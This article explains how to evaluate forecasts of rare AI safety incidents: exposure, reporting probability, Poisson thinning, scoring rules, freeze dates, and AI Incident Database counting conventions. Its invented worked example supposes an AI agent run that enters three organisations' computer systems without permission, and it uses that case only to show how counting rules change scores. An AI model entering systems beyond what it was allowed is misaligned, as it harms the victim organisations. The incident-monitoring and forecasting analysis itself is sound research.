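# Evaluation windows for forecasts of rare AI safety incidents when base rates change

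## What is forecast, and why the base rate moves

An AI safety incident is an event that meets a written definition of harm, near harm or unauthorised action involving an AI system. Public collections gather reports of these events. Examples are the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers and press reports, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Forecasters try to predict what these collections will contain, and evaluators judge the forecasts by comparing them with the record over a period called the evaluation window. This comparison is hard because serious incidents are rare and the expected number changes for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the systems are.

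Suppose a forecaster expects two incidents in the next six months, and nine are reported. The forecaster may have underrated the risk. But nine reports could also appear if each use of the systems stayed as dangerous as before, while people used them much more and a new disclosure rule brought out incidents that would once have stayed hidden. The forecast of the count was poor in either case, but the count alone doesn't show whether the forecast of risk was poor too.

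### Probabilities, counts and waiting times

Forecasts of incidents come in three forms. A probability forecast gives the chance of at least one incident by some date. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) for the chance that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster said 70%.

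A count forecast predicts the number of incidents in a period. In Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026), users of a public forecasting site estimated how many healthcare incidents and hazards the OECD would report for February to May 2026. They divided their probability among five ranges, and at one point put 72.5% on 105 to 134.

A waiting-time forecast is an estimate of the time until the next incident, or until the k-th. The same panel at Forecasting Research also made this kind of forecast. Assuming the major harm event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035.

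Counts and waiting times describe the same process. Random's *Thinning and Superposition*, a chapter of an online probability text, states that at least k events have happened by time t exactly when the k-th event has arrived by time t. A forecaster who gives a full distribution for the count at every date has therefore also given a distribution for every waiting time. A single probability of "at least one" incident gives much less information. Someone who expects two incidents and someone who expects nine will both answer "very likely", and both will be right if one incident is reported.

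### Exposure, underlying rate and reporting

Three quantities determine how many reports to expect. Exposure, written E, is the amount of use in which an incident could happen, such as miles driven by autonomous cars or sessions run by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps for a user). Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". The underlying rate, λ, is the expected number of true incidents per unit of exposure. This is what most people mean when they ask how risky a system is. The reporting probability, r, is the chance that a true incident reaches the source used for counting. If all three stay constant within a window, the expected count of reported incidents, μ, is their product:

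μ = λ × E × r

The base rate is the expected number of reported incidents per unit of calendar time. It changes when λ changes, and just as readily when use grows or reporting improves.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) split raw incident counts into the same three factors in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. Three people worked on both papers, so the agreement is not quite independent, but both groups borrow the split from epidemiology, where it is standard. Splitting the counts can reverse a conclusion. Mengesha and colleagues estimated, from rough public proxies, that harmful chatbot responses to US users in conversations about suicide or self-harm rose by a factor of about 1.7 between 2024 and 2025. Conversations of that kind rose by a factor of about 3. On those figures, harmful responses per conversation fell by more than 40% even though their total rose.

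Of the three, r is the hardest to estimate because it combines several steps into one number. Somebody has to notice the incident, somebody has to disclose it, and the source has to record it. Detection is uneven. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. For the last step, the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that the recorded events are likely only a subset of those that occur.

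The reporting rate r also changes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, describes two opposing effects on reporting to the AI Incident Database. Public attention to AI brings in more reports, and attention tends to grow with use, so r and E can rise together. But as AI becomes routine, individual failures become less newsworthy and may get less coverage. The paper's guess is that growing underreporting heavily outweighs the attention effect. Figures that AI companies publish about misuse of their own products have a different weakness, since a company that invests more in detection will find more misuse to disclose.

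### The Poisson distribution

The product λ × E × r gives only the average number of reports. An evaluator also needs a distribution to calculate how likely nine reports are when the average is two. The Poisson distribution is the usual first choice for rare events.

Take a very large number n of agent sessions. Let each have the same tiny chance of causing an incident, and let no session affect any other. If the expected total is m, the chance per session is m/n, and the chance that every session passes without an incident is (1 − m/n) multiplied by itself n times. As n grows, this approaches e^(−m), where e is about 2.718. The same reasoning for exactly k incidents leads to the Poisson formula:

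P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Here k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, and 0! is 1. With a mean of 2, the formula gives a 14% chance of no incidents, 27% for one, 27% for two, 18% for three and 9% for four. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, equals the mean, so a count typically differs from its mean by about the square root of the mean. That difference is about 1.4 when the mean is 2, and 3 when the mean is 9.

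So far m counts true incidents, and equals λ × E. The record holds only the reported ones. Suppose that each true incident reaches the record with probability r, independently of the rest. *Merging and Splitting Poisson Processes*, a page of a probability textbook, solves the same problem for restaurant customers who may or may not buy a drink. For the record to show k reports, there must have been some number n of true incidents, at least k, of which k came to light and n − k did not. Adding up the probabilities over every possible n gives

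P(k reports) = Σ [e^(−m) m^n / n!] × [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × r^k (1 − r)^(n − k)

The two n! terms cancel. The factor e^(−m) (mr)^k / k! does not depend on n and comes out in front. What remains is the sum of (m(1 − r))^(n − k) / (n − k)!, which is the standard series for e^(m(1 − r)). Multiplying the two parts gives e^(−mr) (mr)^k / k!, which is the Poisson formula again with mean m × r. Reported incidents therefore follow a Poisson distribution with mean μ = λ × E × r, and the chance of an empty record is

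P(no reported incident) = e^(−μ)

Mathematicians call this operation thinning. The number of reported incidents and the number of unreported ones are independent of each other. Random illustrates this with a counter that detects some radioactive particles and misses others. If λ, E and r are known, the expected number of unreported incidents is λ × E × (1 − r), however many were reported. A quarter with few reported incidents is therefore not evidence that few went unreported. Abraham and colleagues make the same point when they class a record with no incidents as "absence of evidence".

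### An invented example

This example, which recurs throughout, uses invented figures. Exposure is measured in billions of agent sessions and grows by half each quarter. The underlying rate stays at 0.5 incidents per billion sessions all year, so the agents' safety doesn't change. Midway through the year, a new disclosure rule doubles the probability that an incident is reported, from 0.4 to 0.8. For now, every report appears in the same quarter as its incident.

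| Quarter | Exposure E | Underlying rate λ | Reporting probability r | Expected true incidents | Expected reports μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 13.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6.75 | 5.4 |

The sum of independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, so we can add the quarters together. The expected number of reports is 2 in the first half-year and 9 in the second. This 4.5-fold increase comes entirely from exposure, which rose by a factor of 2.25 (from 10 units to 22.5), and reporting, which doubled. The expected number of unreported incidents fell from 3 to 2.25.

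The forecast of two reports from the beginning was exactly right for the first half-year but badly wrong for the second, even though the forecaster's estimate of the risk per session was still exactly right. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because with a true mean of 2, nine or more reports occur in only about one in 4,200 windows.

Waiting times change just as much. If reports arrive at a constant rate within each quarter, the median wait for the next one falls from about 79 days at the start of the year to about 12 days at the start of the fourth quarter.

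All of this assumes that incidents are independent and that r is constant within each quarter. Real incidents often violate both assumptions. One flaw in a widely used model can cause failures in many places at once, and Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether such repeats count as one incident or many. A notorious case can also lead journalists to look for similar ones, which raises r for every incident that follows. This causes overdispersion, meaning that counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. Suppose that reports in the invented first half-year always came in pairs, with one pair expected. The mean would still be 2, but the variance would be 4, the chance of an empty record would rise from 14% to 37%, and nine or more reports would occur in about one in 270 windows instead of one in 4,200.

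Severe incidents surely reach the press more often than trivial ones, but this variation alone does not cause this problem. If each incident's chance of being reported depends only on its own severity, the reported count is still Poisson, with r as the average chance. The problem arises when something raises or lowers many incidents' chances together, or when the mix of severe and trivial incidents changes over time.

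### Scores, power and windows

Once the window closes, the evaluator grades each forecast with a scoring rule, which computes a number from the forecast and the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the distribution they believe, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) gives two strictly proper rules for a yes/no event, the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better under both rules.

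In the first half-year of the invented example, the probability of at least one report is 1 − e^(−2), or 0.865. An honest forecast of 0.865 scores 0.018 on the Brier rule and 0.145 on the log rule if a report appears, and 0.748 and 2 if none does. When the true probability is q, the expected Brier score of a forecast p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest at p = q. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, gives a short proof that this minimum is q(1 − q). A forecaster who believes 0.865 but announces 0.99 worsens the expected Brier score from 0.117 to 0.133. The expected log score worsens more, from 0.40 to 0.63, because the log rule penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

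*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) notes that if two forecasters both make the best use of what they know, and one knows more, a strictly proper scoring rule gives that one the better expected score. That extra knowledge could be the date of the disclosure rule. A forecaster may therefore score better on reported incidents by understanding reporting better, without understanding risk any better.

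Scores based on a handful of incidents are noisy, so tests that rely on them can have low statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of a stated size when it exists. Suppose that the underlying rate in the invented example had doubled without the evaluator knowing. The evaluator knows E and r, and will announce a rise only if a count at least as high as the one observed would have had less than a 5% chance at the old rate. In the first half-year, that takes six reports. Doubling the rate raises the mean from 2 to 4, and the power is only 21%. In the second half-year, the threshold is fifteen reports, the mean rises from 9 to 18, and the power is 79%.

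Statistical power depends on how many incidents fall inside the window, so it depends on when the evaluator chooses to end it. A calendar window has fixed start and end dates, and chance decides how many incidents fall between them. A fixed-count window ends at the k-th reported incident, however long that takes. A fixed-exposure window ends after a set amount of use, such as ten billion agent sessions. In the invented example, reaching that total takes six months from the start of the year but little more than three from the middle of it.

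## Fixing the event, the deciding date and the closing of the count

To count the incidents in a window, an evaluator needs rules for what qualifies as an incident, how many incidents to count in a complicated case, which date determines whether an incident falls inside the window, and when the count closes. Forecasters need to know these rules before they forecast. If the evaluator sets them afterwards, every choice will favor some forecasters over others, even when nobody intends it.

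A resolvable question needs seven things in writing. The first four are a definition of the event, a severity threshold, a unit of count, and a resolution source (the database, register or publication whose record decides the outcome). The other three are a deciding date, a freeze date (the day the evaluator last reads the source), and rules for entries that editors dispute, merge or withdraw.

### What counts as an incident

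The count depends heavily on the source, because each source defines an incident differently. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for all of 2025, or about 30 a month. It gives a six-month average of 326 a month for the OECD's monitor, with a peak of 435 in January 2026. Human editors review each submission to the database, while the monitor gathers news automatically in many languages. A forecast of "the number of AI incidents" that names no source could be off by a factor of ten by one source's count and still be defensible by the other's.

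The two sources also define an event differently. OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025) is a single entry in the monitor, based on an article about a year of worldwide growth in deepfakes. The AI Incident Database's rules do not count an aggregate study as an incident if it identifies no particular case.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm event to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. To decide whether the system is implicated, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, it is near harm when a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not when the robot detects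 its own fault and shuts down.

In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) introduced the category "issue" for a risk that has not yet led to a known harm. They did so after a backlog of such reports had built up in the review queue. One of their examples is the finding that slight changes to street signs can fool machine learning systems, which becomes an incident only when somebody exploits the weakness. A forecaster who counts laboratory demonstrations as incidents will therefore predict too many, even if they understand the technology well.

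The database's severity threshold is low. A court filing that a lawyer later corrected can qualify, although a chatbot outage that only annoyed thousands of users can't. An evaluator who cares about serious incidents has to add a higher threshold and decide whose facts determine whether a case meets it. The database records public allegations without judging whether they are true, so if a question requires "at least ten people injured" and the police, the company and the victims' lawyers give different numbers, the record may contain all three. The question should name the authority whose figure counts, or state that the figure in the record's description will be used.

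### One record or several

If a single run of an AI agent breaks into the computer systems of three organisations, it could count as one incident, because there was one run and one failure, or as three, because there were three victims. Under the AI Incident Database's current rules, it could count as four.

Atherton and McGregor let editors treat a campaign as one incident when the source presents it as one bounded operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. They usually prefer separate incidents when distinct victims, dates, countries or mechanisms are independently documented and a separate record would help people find the case. In the second version of their guide, dated 1 October 2026, they also clarify that a campaign can have its own record alongside records for its parts, so the run could have four records, one for the whole run and one for each of the three organisations.

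*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 108 records that the database added from November 2025 to January 2026. One record covers at least 19 occasions when Waymo's self-driving cars passed stopped school buses, and another covers fraudulent investment advertisements with 5,000 Swedish victims. Five scams that used Elon Musk's likeness, however, each have their own record. The Musk scams involved different victims at different times, and separate records make them easier to find. Editors divide incidents into records to help readers, so nobody should expect the number of records to be proportional to the number of failures.

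Editors cannot always separate the events in the original reports. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes investigations that group car accidents without enough technical detail to tell them apart. It also discusses language models with millions of users, where even a small error rate can affect thousands of people in similar ways. The database handles such repetition with "variants", which are distinct events that involve the same system as a known incident and have substantially similar causes and harms. Editors can file a variant under the incident it resembles instead of opening a new one. This saves work, but a hundred repetitions of a failure may then add nothing to a count of incident numbers.

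For forecasts of risk, the best unit for counting incidents is usually the one that matches the measure of exposure. In the invented example, exposure is the number of agent sessions, so the natural unit is the session that went wrong. If the evaluator counted affected organisations instead, the underlying rate λ would rise whenever each bad session reached more victims, even if bad sessions became no more common. A session that harmed several organisations would also add several incidents at once, and a simple Poisson distribution doesn't account for this clustering. Counting organisations can make sense when the question is about damage, since harm to three victims is worse than harm to one, but the forecaster then needs to predict both the number of bad sessions and how far each one spreads.

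### Four dates for one event

An incident has at least four dates: when it occurred, when somebody discovered it, when the public learned of it, and when an editor entered it in the database. These dates can fall in different quarters or even years.

The date of occurrence suits a forecast of risk best, because it places each incident in the same period as the use that produced it. It is also the hardest date to establish. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components entered the process, and it is also unclear when the harm ended, since many of the children went into foster care.

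The date of discovery is usually known only to the company that ran the system, which may never publish it, so outsiders can rarely use it to resolve a question. It still has some value when a regulator requires companies to state it, because it separates the time a company took to notice an incident from the time it took to tell anyone.

The date of public disclosure is easy to verify, since articles and company statements are dated. But a question that counts incidents by that date asks forecasters to predict disclosures rather than incidents. A company can move an incident from one quarter to the next by publishing a few days later, and a single disclosure can include cases from several earlier quarters, when people used the systems less.

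The date of entry is the most exact of the four, and a count that uses it is complete on the last day of the window, but it also depends on how much time the editors had. Of the 108 records in Atherton's roundup, 107 have an incident date, and 45 of these dates fall before November 2025, when the roundup's three-month period began. Anyone forecasting new entries for that period had to predict how many old cases the editors would add as well as how many new ones would arise.

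The roundup doesn't give the date each record entered the database, but the record numbers narrow it down. If editors number records in the order they create them, a record can't have been created before any incident with a lower number occurred. This gives a minimum delay for four of the records below and a maximum for the first.

| Record and subject | Incident date | Entry in the database | Delay |
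|---|---|---|---|
| 1361: Waymo car reportedly struck a child in California | 23 January 2026 | 24 to 31 January 2026 | 8 days at most |
| 1360: US official reportedly put sensitive files into ChatGPT | 15 July 2025 | 24 to 31 January 2026 | 193 days or more |
| 1359: deepfake influencers reportedly sold fraudulent wellness products | 4 March 2025 | 24 to 31 January 2026 | 326 days or more |
| 1324: clinical AI company allegedly made misleading claims | 18 September 2024 | 28 December 2025 or later | 466 days or more |
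| 1336: deepfake videos in the Delhi election | 7 February 2020 | 7 January 2026 or later | 2,161 days or more |

The first three records have consecutive numbers, and editors probably created them within about a week of each other. They all belong to the first quarter of 2026 when sorted by date of entry, but to three different quarters when sorted by incident date.

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to set the database's "incident date" to the date of the harmful event if they can. If they can't, the options are, in order, the date of the first harm in a continuing episode, the earliest event in a series, a lawsuit or investigation, the first public report, and the main source's publication. The field therefore holds mostly dates of occurrence but also some dates of disclosure. A question should probably still use the field, because otherwise the evaluator would have to research every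 date again. But it should state that the date in the record is decisive even when another source suggests a better one.

### How the rules change a score

From here on, the invented example drops the assumption that every report appears in the same quarter as its incident. The forecast for the second quarter was a mean of 1.2 reports, which gives a 70% chance of at least one under a Poisson distribution.

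In this example, only one incident in that quarter ever comes to light. On 20 May an agent run enters three organisations' systems. The developer discovers it on 2 July and discloses it on 10 August, and the editors of an invented register add it on 24 September with 20 May as the incident date. The table shows the same forecast's scores under different rules. The first two score columns are for the statement "at least one", and the last is the logarithmic score of the full Poisson forecast of the count. Lower scores are better throughout.

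| Freeze date and unit | Count | Brier score, at least one | Log score, at least one | Log score, exact count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 0 | 0.488 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 30 September, one per run | 1 | 0.091 | 0.36 | 1.02 |
| 30 September, one per organisation | 3 | 0.091 | 0.36 | 2.44 |
| 30 September, run and organisations | 4 | 0.091 | 0.36 | 3.65 |

The forecast and the event are the same in all four rows. On 30 June the forecaster seems to have overestimated the risk, but three months later the forecast looks good. If the register opens a record for every organisation as well as one for the run, the forecaster seems to have badly underestimated the risk.

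The answer to the yes/no question depends on the freeze date but not on the counting unit, because one record is enough to settle it. This is an advantage of probability forecasts when people can't agree on how to count, and it partly makes up for how little information these forecasts give.

If the evaluator counts incidents by disclosure date, the case belongs to the third quarter, and the second quarter's count stays at zero no matter how long the evaluator waits. Even a forecaster who understood the risk perfectly would have had to guess that the developer would be slow to disclose the incident in order to forecast that count correctly.

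A complete version of the invented question might read as follows:

> How many incidents in which an AI agent entered an outside organisation's computer systems without permission, with an incident date from 1 April to 30 June, will the register list at the end of 30 September? Failed attempts do not count. Each agent run counts once, however many organisations it entered, and merged records count once. Records the editors have withdrawn by the freeze date do not count, and later changes to the register do not alter the result.

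This wording leaves little for a judge to decide, so if the register wrongly dates an incident to 2 July, the question must still be resolved using that date. An evaluator could keep the power to correct obvious errors, but forecasters would then also have to predict the evaluator's decisions. For a long series of forecasts, the mechanical rule seems better, because a few wrong dates will do less damage than repeated arguments about which dates are wrong. A judge is more useful for a single question about a catastrophe, because one mistake can determine the whole result.

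### Totals that change after publication

The total for a year can depend on when somebody reads the database. Voice&Data, an Indian technology magazine, reported 346 incidents for 2025, based on an analysis by the news site Cybernews that was public by late January 2026. Stanford HAI published a figure of 362 in April.

Late entries could explain the whole difference of 16. In Atherton's roundup, the first record with a 2026 incident date is number 1328. Seventeen later records have 2025 dates, so editors probably added them in January. That number is close to 16, but it is weak evidence because Voice&Data gives no cut-off date for its count, and some of the 17 may already be among the 346. The database also kept changing between January and April. A different counting rule, such as one for undated records, could account for part of the gap too. Late entries are the more likely explanation,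 and comparing dated copies of the database from January and April could settle the matter.

These additions are not unusual. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) for February and March 2025 mentions incidents that the editors had previously missed. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) for August to October reports that some cases surfaced late and others took longer to process. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) warns that its figures may not match the latest totals because the database also changes for past years.

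Counts can also fall. Atherton and McGregor direct editors to reconsider a record when later reporting undermines it, for example when a supposed deepfake turns out to be genuine footage. If no evidence of AI involvement remains, editors may remove the record from the incident collection. When they find two records for one event, they can retire one incident number and redirect it to the other. An evaluator who subtracts the lowest incident number from the highest will miss both kinds of change.

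Revisions to incident counts make it harder to compare years. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives 233 incidents for 2024, as does the 2026 edition. But Atherton's roundup includes seven incidents from 2024 that editors added only after October 2025. Unless other records for that year were removed, a fresh count would be at least 240. The rise from 2024 to 2025 is 55% with the old count and at most 51% with the new one.

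For measuring growth, the old figure is fairer than the fresh count. Stanford HAI published each total in the spring after the year it describes, so late reports had a similar amount of time to arrive for both. A count of 2024 made in 2026 includes an extra year of late reports. An evaluator who compares forecasts for several windows should likewise count the incidents in each window at the same interval after it closes, such as 90 days.

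### A health-sector count and a catastrophe

The Good Judgment Open question on health-sector incidents gets several of these things right. It names the OECD monitor as the source, gives the exact industry filter, and specifies the months from February to May 2026. It also shows how the monthly totals were added up for earlier years, with 9, 15, 17 and 18 making 59 in 2024, and 18, 26, 27 and 32 making 103 in 2025.

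Forecasters had reason to be suspicious of the rise from 59 to 103. OECD's *Event Registry data*, a note on the monitor's methods, describes an incident-detection system that the monitor used before November 2024. The first total covers months before that change, and the second covers months after it. If the OECD did not recount the earlier months with the new method, some of the 75% increase may have come from the change in method. A forecaster who extended the trend would then have assumed that a one-time change in r, the reporting probability, would happen again.

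The older method also gives an idea of how inaccurate such a count can be. It used a language model to decide whether a sentence in a news article described an AI incident. In the OECD's test, 89% of the sentences it flagged did describe one, and it found 90% of the sentences that it should have flagged. The model did worse at sorting incidents, scoring only 57% for the type of harm. The note also lists industry, the label that the Good Judgment Open question depends on, but gives no accuracy figure for it.

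The question has no freeze date. Good Judgment Open planned to suspend forecasting on 29 May and determine the outcome "once chart data for May 2026 are available". That could mean the first day the chart showed all of May, or a day some weeks later, when late reports had come in. Anyone who opens the chart now may see a different total from the one used to decide the question.

Because the question divides the possible totals into ranges, a small difference in the total could change the score a lot. The crowd gave 72.5% to the range from 105 to 134 and 18.5% to the range from 135 to 164, so its log score would be 0.32 with a total of 134 and 1.69 with a total of 135. A late article or a merged entry can move the total across a boundary, so a question with ranges needs an exact freeze date even more than one with a single number as its answer.

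Later forecasts were also easier to make. Someone who answered in mid-February had to predict nearly four months, while someone who answered in late May could read most of the total from the chart. An evaluator should compare only forecasts made on the same day, or record the date of each and treat late forecasts as a different task.

Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* asks whether such an event will cause at least 100 deaths or at least $1 billion in economic damage, in 2021 dollars. In November 2025 the 135 forecasters had a median of 75% and a mean of 64.1%. The difficulties here are in defining the event. The count hardly matters, because one event is enough and an editor is unlikely to take years to notice a disaster on that scale.

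"Malfunction" seems to exclude deliberate misuse, which is a large part of the AI Incident Database. A billion-dollar deepfake fraud would be an enormous incident there, but the software would have worked as its user intended. "Event" is even harder to interpret. If a faulty diagnostic system contributes to 100 deaths in 40 hospitals over two years, the answer is yes if this counts as one event, but if it counts as 100 events, none of them comes close to the threshold. Whether the harm is severe enough therefore depends on how events are counted. Someone also has to decide how much an AI system must contribute to a disaster to have precipitated it.

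The result under the dollar threshold can depend on the freeze date, because estimates of economic damage often grow for years after a disaster as courts and insurers finish their work. Damage from an event in December 2031 might be estimated at $700 million when the period ends and $1.2 billion two years later. The event would fall inside the window either way, but the question would resolve yes only if the freeze date were late enough to include the higher estimate.

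Probabilities also can't be transferred directly between questions with different thresholds. Forecasting Research's survey set its threshold at 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. A malfunction that killed 60 people and did little economic damage would count in that survey but not on Metaculus, while one that did $2 billion in damage and killed no one would count only on Metaculus. Neither question is a stricter version of the other, and their end dates also differ.

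### When to stop counting

A late freeze date captures more of the incidents that belong to a window, but it delays the score. Atherton's roundup gives some idea of how slowly the missing incidents are added. Among the records added from November 2025 to January 2026, five have incident dates in the first quarter of 2025, seven in the second and nine in the third. Another twelve are from October. The numbers fall slowly with the age of the incident. A count of second-quarter incidents on 30 September 2025 would have missed at least those seven, and a count on 30 June would also have missed the second-quarter incidents that editors added over the summer.

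The AI Incident Database publishes a chart that can help with this choice, though it covers only part of the delay. According to the database's *Apps and Summaries*, the "Reporting Lag" view measures the time from an incident to the first published report about it. The chart leaves out the time from that report to an entry in the database, so a forecaster who relied on it alone would expect the count to be complete too soon.

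The longer a count stays open, the more likely its source is to change how it finds or defines incidents. The OECD replaced its detection method in November 2024, and the AI Incident Database published new editorial rules in October 2026. A count that stays open across such a change mixes two definitions, and the late additions may come mostly from the change rather than from late reports. A forecaster who waits two years for a score also learns little from it, because the systems in question may no longer be in use.

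An evaluator could sensibly announce two freeze dates in advance, one for a provisional score soon after the window closes and one for a final score perhaps a year later, and state then which score will decide any ranking. Otherwise the evaluator will be tempted to stop at whichever date gives the more interesting result. Statistical methods can estimate how many reports are still missing at the provisional date, but only with records of past reporting delays.

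Forecasters need to know the freeze date because a later date gives more incidents time to reach the source, which raises the reporting probability r. In the invented second quarter, the expected total is 1.2 reports. If only half of them arrive by 30 June, a forecaster who knows this should use the same estimate of risk to give a mean of 0.6 for a count that closes that day and 1.2 for a count that closes once all the reports have arrived.

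On the freeze date, the evaluator should save a dated copy of the source. For the AI Incident Database, this can be the complete public download and the edition of the editorial guide then in force. Atherton and McGregor warn that an export may lag behind the live site, so the question should specify which of the two will be used to resolve it. For the OECD monitor, the copy should include the chart, the filter settings and the list of entries behind the total. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) provides a simple example, as its suggested citation points readers to a version of the page archived on 4 March 2026.

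A second copy, saved on the day forecasting opens, is almost as valuable. It preserves the past totals that forecasters could see, which the source may later revise. By comparing the two copies, the evaluator can also find every old incident that editors added in between and measure how late they added it.

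## Separating growth in use, changes in reporting and changes in risk

In the invented example, the rise from 2 expected reports to 9 is the product of three factors: 2.25 for exposure, 2 for reporting and 1 for the underlying rate. An evaluator who sees only the counts can't recover these factors. If the disclosure rule had changed nothing and the agents had become twice as dangerous, the factors would be 2.25, 1 and 2, and each quarter's expected count would be the same as in the example.

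Collecting more incidents doesn't solve this. Under a Poisson distribution, the probability of any count depends only on the product λ × E × r, so two explanations with the same product fit every record equally well. Even an evaluator who knows E exactly can estimate only λ × r, the number of reported incidents per unit of use (the "reported rate").

To separate exposure, reporting probability and the underlying rate, the evaluator needs information from outside the count. Estimating exposure requires data on use. Estimating the reporting probability requires either a second record of the same incidents or good knowledge of how incidents reach the source. Dividing the count by both gives an estimate of the underlying rate, λ, so any error in either one becomes an error in λ.

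### Measuring exposure

Growth in use is relatively easy to account for with autonomous cars, because regulators can obtain both the number of crashes and the miles driven, as Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*. Nobody keeps a register of the deepfakes people generate, and it isn't obvious whether to count files, viewers or occasions for harm. In hiring, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems, but employers don't have to disclose how many decisions AI influences. The number of companies using these systems can hardly grow, so an evaluator who used it as the denominator would mistake further growth in use for growth in risk.

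Santoro, who advised the project behind the two 2026 incident-monitoring papers discussed below, suggests measuring harm in healthcare per model output, per clinical decision made with AI assistance, or per patient encounter in which an AI system was active. A single hospital stay can produce hundreds of outputs. If a hospital adds background alerts that no clinician reads, harm per output falls even though patients are no safer.

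Evaluators often bring exposure into the calculation with a Poisson regression. For period t, the model is

log μ_t = log E_t + a + b × x_t

In the invented example, x_t is 0 in the first half-year and 1 in the second. The software estimates a and b from the counts but fixes the coefficient of log E_t at 1, so doubling use doubles the expected count if nothing else changes. Statisticians call a term with a fixed coefficient an offset. If the counts are 2 and 9, e^a is 2/10, or 0.2 reports per billion sessions, and e^b is (9/22.5) / (2/10), or 2.

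The regression correctly shows that the reported rate doubled, but it can't separate the effect of the disclosure rule from that of more dangerous agents. Quarterly figures help a little. The reported rate is 0.2 in both early quarters and 0.4 in both later ones, and a sudden jump when a rule takes effect looks more like a change in reporting than a gradual loss of safety. This argument would fail if a developer had released a new model in the same week. The counts are also so small that an approximate 95% interval for the factor of 2 runs from 0.4 to 9.

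Most evaluators have to replace E with a proxy that they hope grows in proportion to use. If the proxy is always half the true exposure, the error cancels in comparisons over time, but if it grows at a different rate from exposure, those comparisons are biased. For example, if registered accounts grew by a factor of 1.5 while sessions grew by 2.25, an evaluator using accounts as the proxy would find that the reported rate had tripled when it had actually doubled. The regression's margin of error wouldn't include this error, because an offset treats exposure as known.

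*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works for an AI insurance company, illustrates how much the choice of proxy matters. The paper combines four series on incidents with generative AI, including lawsuits and company disclosures, and five series on its use. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.77 times its starting value and the usage index to 19.26 times, so incidents per unit of use fell to 19.6% of their 2023 level. That figure is 11.2% without ChatGPT's weekly users and 30.9% without the AI Incident Database.

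The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 combinations tested in the paper, so the direction of the change is much better supported than its size. But the drop was far smaller in the paper's only comparison within a single company. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about an eighth. Underreporting has probably also grown, according to the paper, so part of the larger fall may come from a change in r.

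The choice of proxy can determine whether risk seems high or normal. Abraham and colleagues had no count of deepfakes, so they used the stars that people give to eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site for sharing software. They halved the weight of each star every 24 months to allow for tools becoming obsolete. From February to September 2025 there were about 13 deepfake incidents a month, the most in their data, yet the adjusted risk was close to its historical average because the star index had grown so much. They leave open whether risk really returned to normal. Stars seem a weak basis for deciding this, because people can star a tool without using it, and users of commercial apps may never visit GitHub.

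### Monitoring questions and four trajectories

Mengesha and colleagues offer a procedure for comparing two periods when exposure data are poor. The analyst begins with a monitoring question that names the subjects, their opportunity for harm, the harmful event and the period. In their self-harm case, the subjects are conversations between US users and chatbots, and the opportunity for harm arises when users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harmful event is a response that encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, and the periods are 2024 and 2025.

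The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for each period, using the best evidence available. Direct measurement from an authoritative source ranks highest, followed by a combination of proxies, then by expert judgment. If experts can't agree, or if their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains. Confidence in the result is the same as confidence in the weaker of the two estimates.

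Comparing the growth of harm with the growth of exposure gives one of four trajectories:

| | Harm per unit of exposure rising | Harm per unit of exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure growing | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure shrinking | Concentrating | Receding |

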